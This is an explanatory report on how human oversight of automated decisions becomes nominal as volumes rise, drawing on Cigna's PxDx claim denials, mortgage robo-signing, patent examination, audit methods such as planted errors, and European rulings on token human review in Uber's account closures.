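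The count of wrongful foreclosures is therefore enormous if it includes every case with a false oath, but much smaller if it includes only borrowers who were not behind on their payments. At 10,000 documents a month, a serious error rate of only 1 percent would mean 100 serious errors a month from a single signer. Few of these errors were likely to come out in court. By June 2010 Stephan had given only three depositions, and he kept no log of what he signed.

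In February 2012, Ally and four other large mortgage companies settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion. The settlement covered many kinds of misconduct besides robo-signing, so the amount doesn't measure how many people lost homes they should have kept.

### How Cigna denied claims in batches

Many states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Normally a nurse screens the claim first, then a *medical director*, a doctor who works for the insurer, reviews it. In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum investigated how the insurer Cigna reviewed claims. Former executives told them that a denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna found it cheaper to pay for many inexpensive tests without reviewing them.

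Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", made denials much faster. Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it would cover each one. Software compares incoming claims with the list, approves those that match, and sends the rest to medical directors. According to former employees, the directors signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

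Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 74 doctors.

Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials alone leaves little time for each. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. Someone who did nothing else for 42 eight-hour days would have had ten seconds per claim.

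The savings depended on keeping reviews short. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. At the time, it paid for every such test without looking at the patient's file. It estimated that the change would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. If a full review had cost $200, reviewing those claims would have cost about $3.6 million, more than Cigna expected to save. Cigna added the test to the list.

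In this case, Cigna began to deny claims that it would not have considered worth denying if a doctor had to examine each one, so it was adding denials rather than shortening an existing review.

### Could a batch review be real?

Cigna told ProPublica that it created PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was refused care. It also says automation gives doctors more time for complex reviews, according to a PBS NewsHour interview carried by OPB. Claims that match the list are paid automatically, but one former Cigna executive objected that the company had already been paying these claims, and the nerve test supports that objection.

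The company gives a more detailed defence in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions. The company says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and could rely on policies based on medical research.

Deciding claims in bulk could be reasonable in some cases. Suppose 50 claims are for the same test and diagnosis, and medical evidence shows that the test never helps patients with that diagnosis. A doctor could spend ten minutes on the question and apply the answer to all 50. That averages only 12 seconds per claim, but the doctor would have made a real medical decision, which is much easier to defend than spending ten seconds on the whole batch.

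Batch review works badly when the decision depends on the individual patient. Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had persistent bone pain, and his doctor ordered a $350 test for vitamin D deficiency. The test confirmed the deficiency, but Cigna's medical director signed a denial of payment through PxDx. Van Terheyden appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and overturned the denial. The case shows how a diagnosis code can leave out the reason for a test, though it doesn't show how common mistaken denials are.

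### The lawsuits against Cigna

Patients sued Cigna in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California in July 2023, alleging that its insurance plans promised a decision by a medical director and that PxDx made the decision instead. Cigna replied that doctors used PxDx, so the doctors made the decisions. The court's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. Judge Dale Drozd held that the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

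California law already allowed only licensed clinicians to deny care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that if doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, as the patients alleged, they could not even oversee the algorithm. He had to assume at this stage that the allegations were true, so he made no finding about what Cigna's doctors did.

Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits because they had not pointed to specific plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also ruled that three of the six patients could not challenge PxDx, because Cigna had evidence that it denied their claims in other ways and they had none to the contrary. The three, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, had apparently misjudged how Cigna reviewed their claims.

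The case was still far from a verdict in August 2026. A *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another patient from the case, leaving two. Later that month, both sides asked for more time in the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under their proposed schedule, the patients would ask by October 29 to represent everyone in the same position, and written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. Lawyers were also coordinating witness interviews with a similar case in Connecticut.

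### What appeals can and can't show

The share of appeals that succeed is a poor measure of how often insurers wrongly deny claims, because very few patients appeal. Cigna expected patients to appeal only 5 percent of PxDx denials. The rate across the industry seems to be lower still. California state senator Josh Becker cited data showing that US insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that patients appealed fewer than 0.2 percent of them, according to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance claims* (2025).

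The table assumes 300,000 denials and an invented success rate of 80 percent. It also assumes that every appeal reaches the right answer.

| Share of denials appealed | Denials reversed | Lowest possible share of wrong denials | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 480 | 0.16% | 99.96% |
| 5% | 12,000 | 4% | 99% |
| 50% | 120,000 | 40% | 90% |

The lowest figure assumes that every unappealed denial was correct, and the highest assumes that every one was wrong. The true figure is presumably well inside this range, but the success rate of appeals doesn't show where, because patients are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a large bill or a doctor who will help with the paperwork. PxDx mostly covers tests and treatments that cost a few hundred dollars, and former employees said Cigna knew that many people would rather pay than appeal.

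A successful appeal also doesn't prove that the first reviewer was careless. Cigna says its doctors overturn denials when patients supply information that establishes medical necessity. If a doctor's office entered the wrong diagnosis code, Cigna might reasonably reject the claim and then pay once the office corrected it. An appeal can fail even when the denial was wrong, as van Terheyden's first appeal did. And nobody appeals when an insurer pays for something it should have refused, so appeals don't reveal that kind of error.

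Appeals are still useful evidence of what a quick review misses. If independent reviewers with the full medical record often reverse denials of one test, the insurer has good reason to check its policy on that test. But estimating the overall error rate would require independent doctors to examine a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed. A sample of 400 would give an estimate accurate to within about five percentage points.

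### Laws that require a clinician to decide

California's SB 1120, which Becker wrote, took effect in January 2025. According to Proskauer's *This New Year, California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional may determine medical necessity under the law. AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity, or base their decisions solely on data about groups of patients.

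SB 1120 probably covers systems like PxDx. Cigna denies that PxDx is an "algorithm", but as the law firm Reed Smith (2024) notes, the law also applies to any "other software tool" that insurers use to analyse medical necessity. Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* reads the law as covering reviews after treatment, which is when Cigna uses PxDx. Insurers that break the law may face civil or criminal penalties.

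But the California Legislature's *California SB 1120* (2024) sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on how many claims one clinician may decide. Its deadlines, such as 72 hours for urgent requests, are maximums. They protect patients from delay, but they also stop an insurer from letting a backlog build when requests increase.

Arizona's House Bill 2175, passed in 2025, requires a medical director to review each medical denial individually and exercise independent judgement. It doesn't set a minimum time for each review or limit how many a director can handle.

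Signing 50 denials in ten seconds would be hard to reconcile with the Arizona law, but a regulator would need records to prove it happened. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect the software but doesn't require insurers to record how long a clinician spent on each claim. Laboratories must keep comparable records for Pap smears. Insurers could probably keep them too at little cost, since Cigna already sends its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases they have cleared.

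## Why rules that require a person let the volume per person rise

An insurer that must have a doctor decide each claim can still choose how many claims to give that doctor each hour. A simple model shows why employers in that position tend to choose a high number.

Suppose an overseer costs the employer *w* dollars an hour and handles *r* items an hour, so each item costs *w/r* in labour. Each extra item an hour raises the chance of a costly error on any one item by *b*, and the employer pays *L* for each error. The part of the cost per item that depends on speed is

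C = w/r + bLr

As the overseer speeds up, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal:

r = √(w ÷ (bL))

With w = $60, b = 0.00001 and L = $10,000, the cheapest rate is √600, or about 24 items an hour. If the employer bears only a quarter of the loss, perhaps because victims trace one error in four back to it, the rate doubles to about 49.

| Items per hour | Labour per item | Expected loss per item, whoever bears it | Employer's cost if it bears the whole loss | Employer's cost if it bears a quarter |
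|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | $5.00 | $1.20 | $6.20 | $5.30 |
| 24 | $2.50 | $2.40 | $4.90 | $3.10 |
| 49 | $1.22 | $4.90 | $6.12 | $2.45 |
| 98 | $0.61 | $9.80 | $10.41 | $3.06 |

An employer that bears a quarter of the loss saves 65 cents an item when each overseer goes from 24 to 49 items an hour, while the loss to everyone else rises by $1.88. A headcount mandate doesn't prevent this, because the employer complies with it however fast the overseers work.

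The model simplifies the calculation in *The optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy*, and its least realistic assumption is that errors rise linearly with speed. Suppose one item in 2,000 contains a costly error. At 50 items an hour, the overseer misses every error, so going faster does no further harm. An employer that bears a quarter of the loss then expects to lose $1.25 an item, and if the overseer signs every 1.2 seconds, labour adds two cents. The total of $1.27 an item is cheaper than any careful check. This employer would have no overseer without a mandate, so it pays for signatures only because the rule requires them.

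The model also leaves out delays, differences between items, the income from extra volume, and the overseer's conscience, which may lead them to slow down or refuse. It assumes the employer knows *b*, which few have measured. The employer saves on labour by the next payroll, but the cost of extra errors may take years to appear.

### What patent examiners did with less time

Patents offer a way to estimate *b*. A US patent examiner searches for earlier inventions and must grant the patent unless the search turns up a reason to refuse. The work takes nineteen hours per application on average, but the patent office cuts the time allowed by 10 to 15 percent at each promotion to a higher pay grade.

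In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman followed individual examiners through these promotions, using more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. The time allowed per application falls by roughly half between grade 7 and grade 14. Examiners searched less, and the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical field, and some promotions raise pay without cutting time, which helps separate the effect of time from that of seniority.

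Under the office's recent allowances, an examiner who gets 19 hours for an application at grade 12 would get 27 hours for it at grade 7 and 14 at grade 14. In a 40-hour week, an examiner would handle 1.5 such applications at grade 7 and 2.8 at grade 14. Each extra application a week therefore raises the chance of a grant by roughly 7 to 14 percentage points. Some of the extra grants may have been correct, but after the promotions, inventors with US patents were less likely to also win one in Europe or Japan, where the patent offices spend more on each application.

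Much of the cost of a bad patent falls on companies that later fight over it in court. *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (Wasserman and Frakes, 2019) concludes that giving examiners more time would save more than it cost, the opposite of what the legal scholar Mark Lemley had found. According to Jotwell, which reviews legal scholarship, the paper estimates that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year and save over $900 million on applications and lawsuits.

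The office has since moved the other way. According to USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025), it raised the standard for fully successful output from 95 to 100 percent of an examiner's goal, and raised the goal itself for grade 15. A grade 15 examiner who just meets the standard used to have 14.8 hours for the application in the example and now has 13.1. Pay did not rise to match, according to JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* (2025). Supervisors must now do at least four in-depth reviews per examiner each quarter, up from two, and a shorter check of every first decision that senior examiners make. These reviews may catch some hasty work, but they also add to the supervisors' workload.

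### More output and too few people to check it

Sometimes the volume rises before any employer decides to speed up. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, separates producing a first version of something from judging whether it is right, and asks what happens when AI makes the first part cheap. When human checkers are short of time, the share of output that gets checked is

φ = m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κG)

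Here, *m* is the share of items that a machine can check, *V* is the human time available, *G* is the number of items and *κ* is the human time each one needs. If a machine can check 20 percent and people have time for half of the rest, 60 percent gets checked. If the volume then doubles, the share checked falls to 40 percent. If a machine can check everything, the share checked stays at 100 percent at any volume.

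Under an approval rule, every item still needs a signature, so the same shortage leads to less thorough checks. Something similar may have happened at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Gan reports that each paper has had about four reviews since 2021 despite the growth in submissions, but that reviews have become shorter since 2022 and reviewers less confident. Naito cites an estimate that AI wrote 21 percent of the reviews for the 2026 conference. Counting the reviews per paper would not reveal these changes.

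Naito's arithmetic on hiring showed that extra staff only delay overload if the volume keeps compounding. At the same 30 percent annual growth, even a permanent 95 percent cut in the load would delay it by only 11.4 years. Licensed staff also take years to train, so the ratio can rise in the meantime.

Careful checking is expensive to reward when errors are rare. Suppose a proper check takes the overseer a dollar's worth of effort, and the employer pays a reward for each item that turns out correct. If one item in 100 arrives with an error, checking raises the chance of the reward by at most one percentage point, so the reward must be at least $100 an item, and at least $1,000 if only one item in 1,000 has an error. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that every payment rule based only on observed accuracy becomes unaffordable as errors become rarer,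 though some more slowly than this one.

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes earlier work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that a rational employer might rely on AI alone, or even prefer less reliable AI because it keeps people alert. A law that requires a human overseer rules out relying on AI alone, but an employer can come close by keeping the overseer and not paying for vigilance.

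Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying overseers a bonus for each one they correct. If 5 percent of items contain a planted error and the bonus is $20, careful checking earns an average of a dollar per item, however rare real errors are. The scheme works only if overseers can't recognise the planted items. It also assumes that overseers respond only to money, which is too cynical about many nurses and pharmacists.

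Workers may also stop checking abruptly rather than gradually. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds, in a theoretical model, that a tiny difference in checking skill can lead one worker to check carefully and another to leave nearly everything to the machine, even though both act rationally. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found a similar jump in an experiment where AI systems, not people, reviewed financial figures that other AI systems had extracted. The instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5 percent. In almost all reviews, the AI reviewers checked either everything or nothing, and the switch between the two came near that rate.

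The overseer's licence adds to the problem because a regulator can punish the person who signed, so part of the loss falls on someone who doesn't set the pace. Naito cites the researcher Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame without having real control. Fear of losing a licence presumably makes some overseers more careful, but a pharmacist, for example, can't hire a second pharmacist to share the work.

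### Or have the tools improved?

A ratio can also rise because a tool makes each check easier. In the model, a tool that cuts *b* by three-quarters has the same effect on the cheapest rate as relieving the employer of three-quarters of the loss.

| | Items per hour | Errors per 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 24 | 24 |
| Employer bears only a quarter of the loss | 49 | 49 |
| Tool cuts *b* by three-quarters | 49 | 12 |

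A good tool and a bad incentive can both raise the ratio. Independent reviewers can tell them apart by re-examining a random sample of cases from before and after the change and comparing error rates. When and where the ratio rises is also evidence. If a tool is responsible, the ratio should rise at sites that adopt it and not at similar sites that don't. If cost-cutting is responsible, the ratio should rise after budget cuts, and rise most where victims have trouble suing. Employers that bear nearly all the losses from their own errors make a useful comparison, because they have little to gain from going faster than the tool allows.

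The patent promotions come close to such a test. They cut examiners' time without giving them a new tool, and scrutiny fell. Future rises in output will be harder to interpret because the USPTO is now giving examiners AI tools while also hiring more examiners.

The argument about tools has a more radical version. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) raises the question of how much efficiency we lose by requiring humans to make final decisions, and cites a fact-checking experiment in which AI alone did better than people and AI together. Where that is true, a higher ratio might improve results, because a busy overseer overrules the machine less often. One fact-checking experiment is weak evidence about surgery or opioids, but it is a reason to test whether an overseer helps before setting a minimum time for the job.

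### What each remedy leaves open

| Remedy | What it restrains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Daily cap | Items per person per day | What counts as an item and how hard each one is |
| Cap on simultaneous tasks | Items in progress at once | The day's total, and two items that need help together |
| Minimum time per item | Haste | Whether the overseer uses the time |
| Outcome standard | Errors that someone measures | Rare errors and those nobody finds |
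| Liability | The profit from going too fast | Losses that victims can't prove or the employer can't pay |
| Ban on quotas | Explicit demands for volume | Staffing levels |
| Limit on submissions | Growth in volume | What happens to the people it turns away |

With liability, the regulator doesn't need to know *b*, and an employer with a better tool can use it to go faster. But if victims trace only one error in four, the employer has to pay $40,000 for each traced error that did $10,000 of harm, or it will still go too fast. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that firms check too little whenever they bear only part of the loss, and suggest strict liability and compulsory insurance. Insurance would help where one disaster could bankrupt the employer, but neither liability nor insurance helps much if nobody discovers the error.

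A cap works even when nobody traces errors, but the regulator has to choose the right number. In the model, a cap that lowers the rate from 49 items an hour to 24 prevents $2.50 of losses per item for $1.28 in extra labour. If each error did only $2,500 of harm, the same cap would cost twice what it saved. Caps can also reduce access to a service, as the closed psychiatric beds in California suggest.

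Outcome standards let employers choose their own methods, but they work only if the overseer affects the outcome. A regulator learns little from a Salmonella test about whether an inspector can spot tumours at 175 birds a minute. Results also arrive after the harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes this point about reviewing a system's overall performance, which can cope with high volume but "sees individual harm late".

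Limits on submissions are rarer, but Naito considers them the only remedy in this group that changes how fast the load grows. Naito proposes scoring each submission by features anyone can count, such as pages and patent claims, and making people who exceed their share wait longer. Hospitals can't ration emergencies this way, and well-funded applicants could still pay to get around some versions of the limit.

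### Changing what counts as one

A cap limits how many units each person may handle, so changing the unit changes the workload the cap allows. The clearest case is the half-slide rule for machine-assisted Pap tests, which inspectors applied inconsistently for years. CAP Today reports that federal inspectors counted slides differently from inspectors for CAP, a pathologists' organisation, who allowed 200 machine-assisted slides if the laboratory kept separate records for them. According to CDC (2016), the FDA published a counting method in July 2010, seven years after it approved the first device.

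Exemptions also let the volume per person rise. Under the federal rule text at OMB.report, technical supervisors who screen slides don't have to count tissue slides towards their 100-slide limit. CAP's *CMS clarifies remote cytology practices for laboratories* reports that a quick check of whether a sample is adequate doesn't count as a separate examination either. Each exemption may be sensible, but the uncounted work still takes time from the same working day.

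The patent office changed a unit, which raised a quota rather than loosening a cap. An application with claims that another country's office has already found allowable now earns an examiner 1.5 credits instead of 2, so an examiner needs four of them to earn the credit that three used to bring. The office says the new value reflects the work involved, and examiners allow these applications at the first decision about twice as often as others. These applications may be easier, or examiners may trust the other office's decision.

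A cap can also become outdated even when its unit stays the same. Suppose the regulator caps the rate at 24 items an hour, and a tool then cuts *b* by three-quarters. Each item now costs $3.10 under the cap, but would cost $2.45 at 49 an hour. The regulator could revise the cap when evidence supports it, though employers would have good reason to supply that evidence and present it favourably.

### Jobs and pay when checking is scarce

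Several economists now argue that when AI can produce almost unlimited output, the scarce resource is people who can check it. Catalini and colleagues predict that firms will pay for expert checkers where liability is high, check only samples as volume grows, and go without experts where failure costs them little. This prediction is theoretical, not estimated from data. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) supports a similar view with a trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 19 percent slower, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. Coding agents have improved greatly since that trial, so the figure is out of date, but the argument still applies where correctness is hard to test.

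Checking can also become a larger part of jobs that weren't designed as oversight. *AI Didn't Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking* (Trattner, 2026) describes how IKEA retrained 8,500 call-centre workers after introducing a chatbot, partly to handle cases the chatbot couldn't resolve. It also cites a survey of more than 2,000 American workers in which 57 percent of managers had fixed or redone work that colleagues had relied on AI to do.

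Scarcity ought to raise overseers' pay, and Catalini and colleagues expect experts' wages to rise. But an employer under a headcount mandate can respond to higher wages by raising the ratio. In the model, if the overseer's cost doubles to $120 an hour, the cheapest rate rises from 24 items an hour to 35, and the employer buys about 29 percent fewer hours for the same volume. A binding cap prevents this, so it strengthens overseers' bargaining position as well as protecting the public. Professional bodies that campaign for caps and employers that oppose them therefore both have a financial interest in the outcome.

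Employment data don't yet show a clear shift from producing to checking. Gan finds that white-collar occupations with more production work have grown more slowly in every period since 2012. This pattern began well before generative AI and did not change after 2022. Payroll records that Gan cites show a 16 percent relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations since late 2022. But Gan's own test of entry-age employment found no effect, and other researchers found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI on hiring.

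The loss of junior jobs matters for mandated roles because people often learn to judge work by doing it. If employers automate beginners' work, Gan's model predicts no immediate change in the number of senior checkers, then a gradual decline as fewer trained people replace those who leave. Nobody has tested this prediction yet. If it is right, employers will face a shortage of qualified overseers years after they cut junior jobs, giving them another reason to ask for higher ratios.

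## How to tell when oversight has become nominal

An employer that asks for a higher ratio usually says its overseers can cope. The eight cases differ widely in how much evidence there is to check that claim.

| Case | Type of rule | Earlier and current ratio | Attention per item | Best evidence on errors | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poultry inspectors | Inspect every bird, with a separate speed limit | 35 birds a minute, now 140 to 175 | 1.7 seconds, now 0.34 to 0.43 | *Salmonella* no more common at plants with speed waivers | Fair for bacteria, poor for visible defects |
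| Pharmacists | Verify every prescription, usually with no cap | No earlier figure; about 19 an hour at CVS, over 50 on busy Houston hospital shifts | 3.2 minutes; under 72 seconds | More reported errors per order on busier shifts | Weak, because many errors go unreported |
| Anesthesiologists | Cap on simultaneous cases | At most 4 since 1998 | 15 minutes an hour per room at the cap | 14 percent more deaths or major complications at three to four rooms than at one to two | Moderate: a large study, but not randomised |
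| Pap smear screeners | Daily cap | 100 slides, now up to 200 with machine help | 4.8 minutes, now as little as 2.4 | The same people missed more above 100 slides a day | Moderate: a direct test, but of six people |
| Ward nurses in California | Cap on simultaneous patients | 6, then 5 from 2005 | 80 minutes a shift, then 96 | Odds of death 7 percent higher per extra patient in Pennsylvania; no clear gain from California's law | Moderate for heavy loads, weak for any given limit |
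| Air traffic controllers | Qualified controller on duty; supervisors may combine positions | No comparable earlier figure; 12 aircraft at Reagan National before the 2025 collision | 5 seconds of each minute | Accident investigations | Strong on single accidents, weak on overall risk |
| Remote vehicle operators | No cap in the US; one person per three driverless taxis in Chinese guidelines | 15 to 20 cars at Cruise in 2023, about 43 at Waymo in 2026 | Depends on how often cars ask for help | Backlog of requests during the San Francisco blackout | Weak, because no company publishes results by ratio |
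| Affidavit signers and insurance doctors | Sign or decide every case, with no cap | No earlier figure; 400 documents a day at GMAC, 121,000 denials in two months by one Cigna doctor | 72 seconds; at most ten seconds | Testimony and company records | Strong on haste, weak on the share of wrong decisions |

Only poultry inspection and Pap smear screening show a clear rise in the ratio. California lowered its limit for nurses, and Medicare has not changed its cap for anesthesiologists. The figures for pharmacies, affidavits and insurance claims show a heavy load but not how it grew. The two robotaxi companies counted their cars differently.

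The attention column is most useful for serial checking. Anesthesiologists, nurses, controllers and remote operators look after several things at once, and an average doesn't show when two of them need help at the same time. It is more useful to know how often that happens and how long a request waits for an answer.

### Four questions

1. Is there time for the required steps?
2. Does the overseer have the information?
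3. Can the overseer stop or change the outcome without penalty?
4. Does the overseer in fact catch errors?

An auditor can check whether overseers have enough time by listing the steps the rule requires, timing people who do them properly, and comparing the result with the time available. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) gives the example of a person who must review 100 reports of 100 pages every day, and so has to read 21 pages a minute. By this comparison, GMAC's affidavit signer had too little time, and a screener who read 200 machine-assisted slides a day would too.

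More time doesn't help an overseer who lacks the necessary information. Cigna's doctors reportedly denied claims without opening patients' files. The Zurich controller in the Überlingen collision had full authority over both aircraft, but no visual collision warning and no working telephone.

An overseer may also know that something is wrong and have good reason to let it pass. AEPD warns of organisations that limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute, or that leave reviewers worse off for disputing one. At CVS, bonuses allegedly gave pharmacists a reason not to investigate suspicious opioid prescriptions. A poultry plant can't cut a government inspector's pay, but the 2026 proposal doesn't clearly let the inspector in charge slow a line just because it is running too fast. Review can also come too late to undo the harm, as when a system wrongly stops a passenger from boarding and a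 reviewer looks at the case only after take-off.

The most important of the four questions is whether the overseer catches errors, and it is often the hardest to answer. The required rechecks of Pap smears give some evidence, but too little to judge how often any one screener misses something serious. For poultry, FSIS's data don't show how many visibly defective birds get past the last inspector.

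A good result on errors can outweigh doubts about whether an overseer has enough time, because one who reliably catches errors evidently does. But having enough time doesn't ensure that an overseer catches errors, since even trained mammogram readers missed many planted cancers in their ordinary work. It still makes sense to check time, information and authority first, because an auditor can often do so in a few days and before anyone is harmed.

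### How each measurement misleads

An auditor can use a log of time per item to show that a review was too short, but not that it was good. A reviewer may leave a file open during lunch, and if the employer sets a minimum time, some people will wait before they click. An average of five minutes may mean that half the files get ten minutes and the other half almost none, so an auditor should look at the shortest reviews as well as the average.

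Another common measure is the override rate, the share of a machine's decisions that a person changes. Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that some official guidance treats a decision as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. Green objects that frequent overrides don't show good judgement. US judges have often overruled algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, which led to more detention. Police in London, by contrast, trusted facial recognition too much, judging its matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

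A low override rate is just as hard to interpret. Suppose two benefits offices each use software to decide 100,000 claims a year, and a person reviews every decision. In each office, the reviewer overrides 100 decisions (0.1 percent), all of them correctly.

| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions by the software | 105 | 5,000 |
| Wrong decisions the reviewer overrides | 100 | 100 |
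| Wrong decisions that get through | 5 | 4,900 |
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 2% |
| Expected catch from 200 planted errors | 190 | 4 |

Office A has a nearly perfect process. Office B's check is almost useless, but its override rate is the same.

To tell the two offices apart, an auditor could add 200 wrong decisions to each office's files over the year and stop any that the reviewer approves from taking effect. If the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, the reviewer in Office A will catch about 190 and the one in Office B about four. Chance might shift either number by about six. Even 20 planted errors would be enough to distinguish these two offices, but smaller differences require more. Reviewers who catch 95 and 85 percent of errors would average 19 and 17 out of 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 200 planted errors they would average 190 and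 170, and chance probably wouldn't explain the difference.

Independent rechecks would also expose Office B. If experts re-examined a random 400 of its approved decisions, they would find about 20 errors. In Office A they would probably find none, but they would probably find none even if the reviewer had approved every decision unread, because the software makes only about one error per thousand decisions. A recheck therefore measures the quality of the final result and may not reveal that the human review adds nothing. It also fails if the second reader relies on the same faulty record as the first, which was the weakness of GMAC's review of its own affidavits.

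Planted errors have their own problems. Airport X-ray software can project images of false weapons into pictures of real bags, then tell screeners whether they caught them. If the same images keep coming back, screeners may learn to recognise them, and a high score won't show whether they would notice an unfamiliar bomb. Planting also makes errors more common, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. The 200 planted errors would nearly triple the number that Office A's reviewer sees in a year, so the test may overstate how well the reviewer normally does. A pharmacy that tests its staff with a wrong bottle also needs a reliable way to keep that bottle from reaching a patient.

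Tests are harder to arrange for parallel monitoring. Nobody can safely stage a near-collision between real airliners, so controllers have to take these tests in a simulator, where they may be more alert than usual. A robotaxi company could send its remote assistants test requests in which the right answer is to wait. It would have to send some during a surge in requests, because an assistant who answers correctly on a quiet afternoon may not do so during a blackout.

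### How European law treats token reviews

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A company can avoid the restriction by having a person decide, which gives it a reason to add a reviewer in name only. The EU's guidelines, which Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) quotes, rule this out. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should consider all the relevant data, and the company should record what the reviewer does and at what stage.

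The AEPD's criteria are close to the first three questions above, including the one about time for each decision. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* reports that the Dutch data protection authority's July 2025 guidance also requires reviewers to consider relevant factors the algorithm did not use. During the consultation, organisations asked whether the guidance would be binding or advisory. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that respondents also called some algorithms virtually impossible to follow. A reviewer of such a system could have plenty of time and still be unable to judge its output.

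In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered whether humans had meaningfully reviewed Uber's decisions to close four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that software had flagged the drivers and that two employees then made the final decision, under internal rules that told them to examine other facts as well. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's summary, explains that the court still treated three of the closures as fully automated. Uber had not shown how its employees influenced those decisions, and there was no sign that it had given the three drivers a chance to respond. According to WageIndicator's *Uber / Drivers*, the court found that Uber had not shown that the work of its risk team in Kraków was "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court accepted this as plausible evidence of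 human involvement.

The ruling depended on whether Uber could show that a person had made a difference. This is a sensible test because the company holds the records and written instructions don't prove that anyone followed them. In AFGE's first case, the US appeals court similarly looked at what the poultry inspectors actually did. But an interview proves only that a person took part, and the fourth driver might still have lost the account by mistake.

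*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, criticises another part of the court's reasoning. The court limited drivers' right to an explanation of the algorithm to fully automated decisions. If a person genuinely reviews a decision, the driver may have no right to learn how the algorithm worked, even if its output largely determined the result. Austria's data protection authority took a broader view in 2020.

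In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had still not given two drivers the information that the appeal court had ordered, and that it owed penalties of €4,000 a day. The total was €584,000, or 146 days of penalties, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* (2023).

That December, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, the EU's highest court held that automatically creating a score can itself be an automated decision if the score plays a decisive role in another company's decision. A bank therefore can't make the decision human by adding a clerk who simply follows the score.

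A much larger penalty came in August 2026, when the Dutch authority fined Uber €825 million over automatic account closures between 2018 and 2022. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention", so the case doesn't settle what counts as token review. Uber disputes the finding and has appealed. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports the company's claim that it never automated permanent closures, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. If Uber persuades the judges that employees took part in some closures, the judges may have to decide whether those employees did enough.

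Stichting WIE International, a foundation that represents drivers, wants to apply the same law to how Uber sets drivers' pay and offers them rides. Its summary of the claim, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, alleges that Uber's system makes these decisions with no human intervention. If the foundation wins, a person at Uber could hardly examine every fare while the passenger waits. Uber would have to rely on a legal exception, change how it sets pay, or hire reviewers who would each supervise a very large number of decisions from the start.

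### Who takes the blame

When oversight is nominal, the overseer can still take the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In this case, the technological system is protected at the expense of the nearest human operator.

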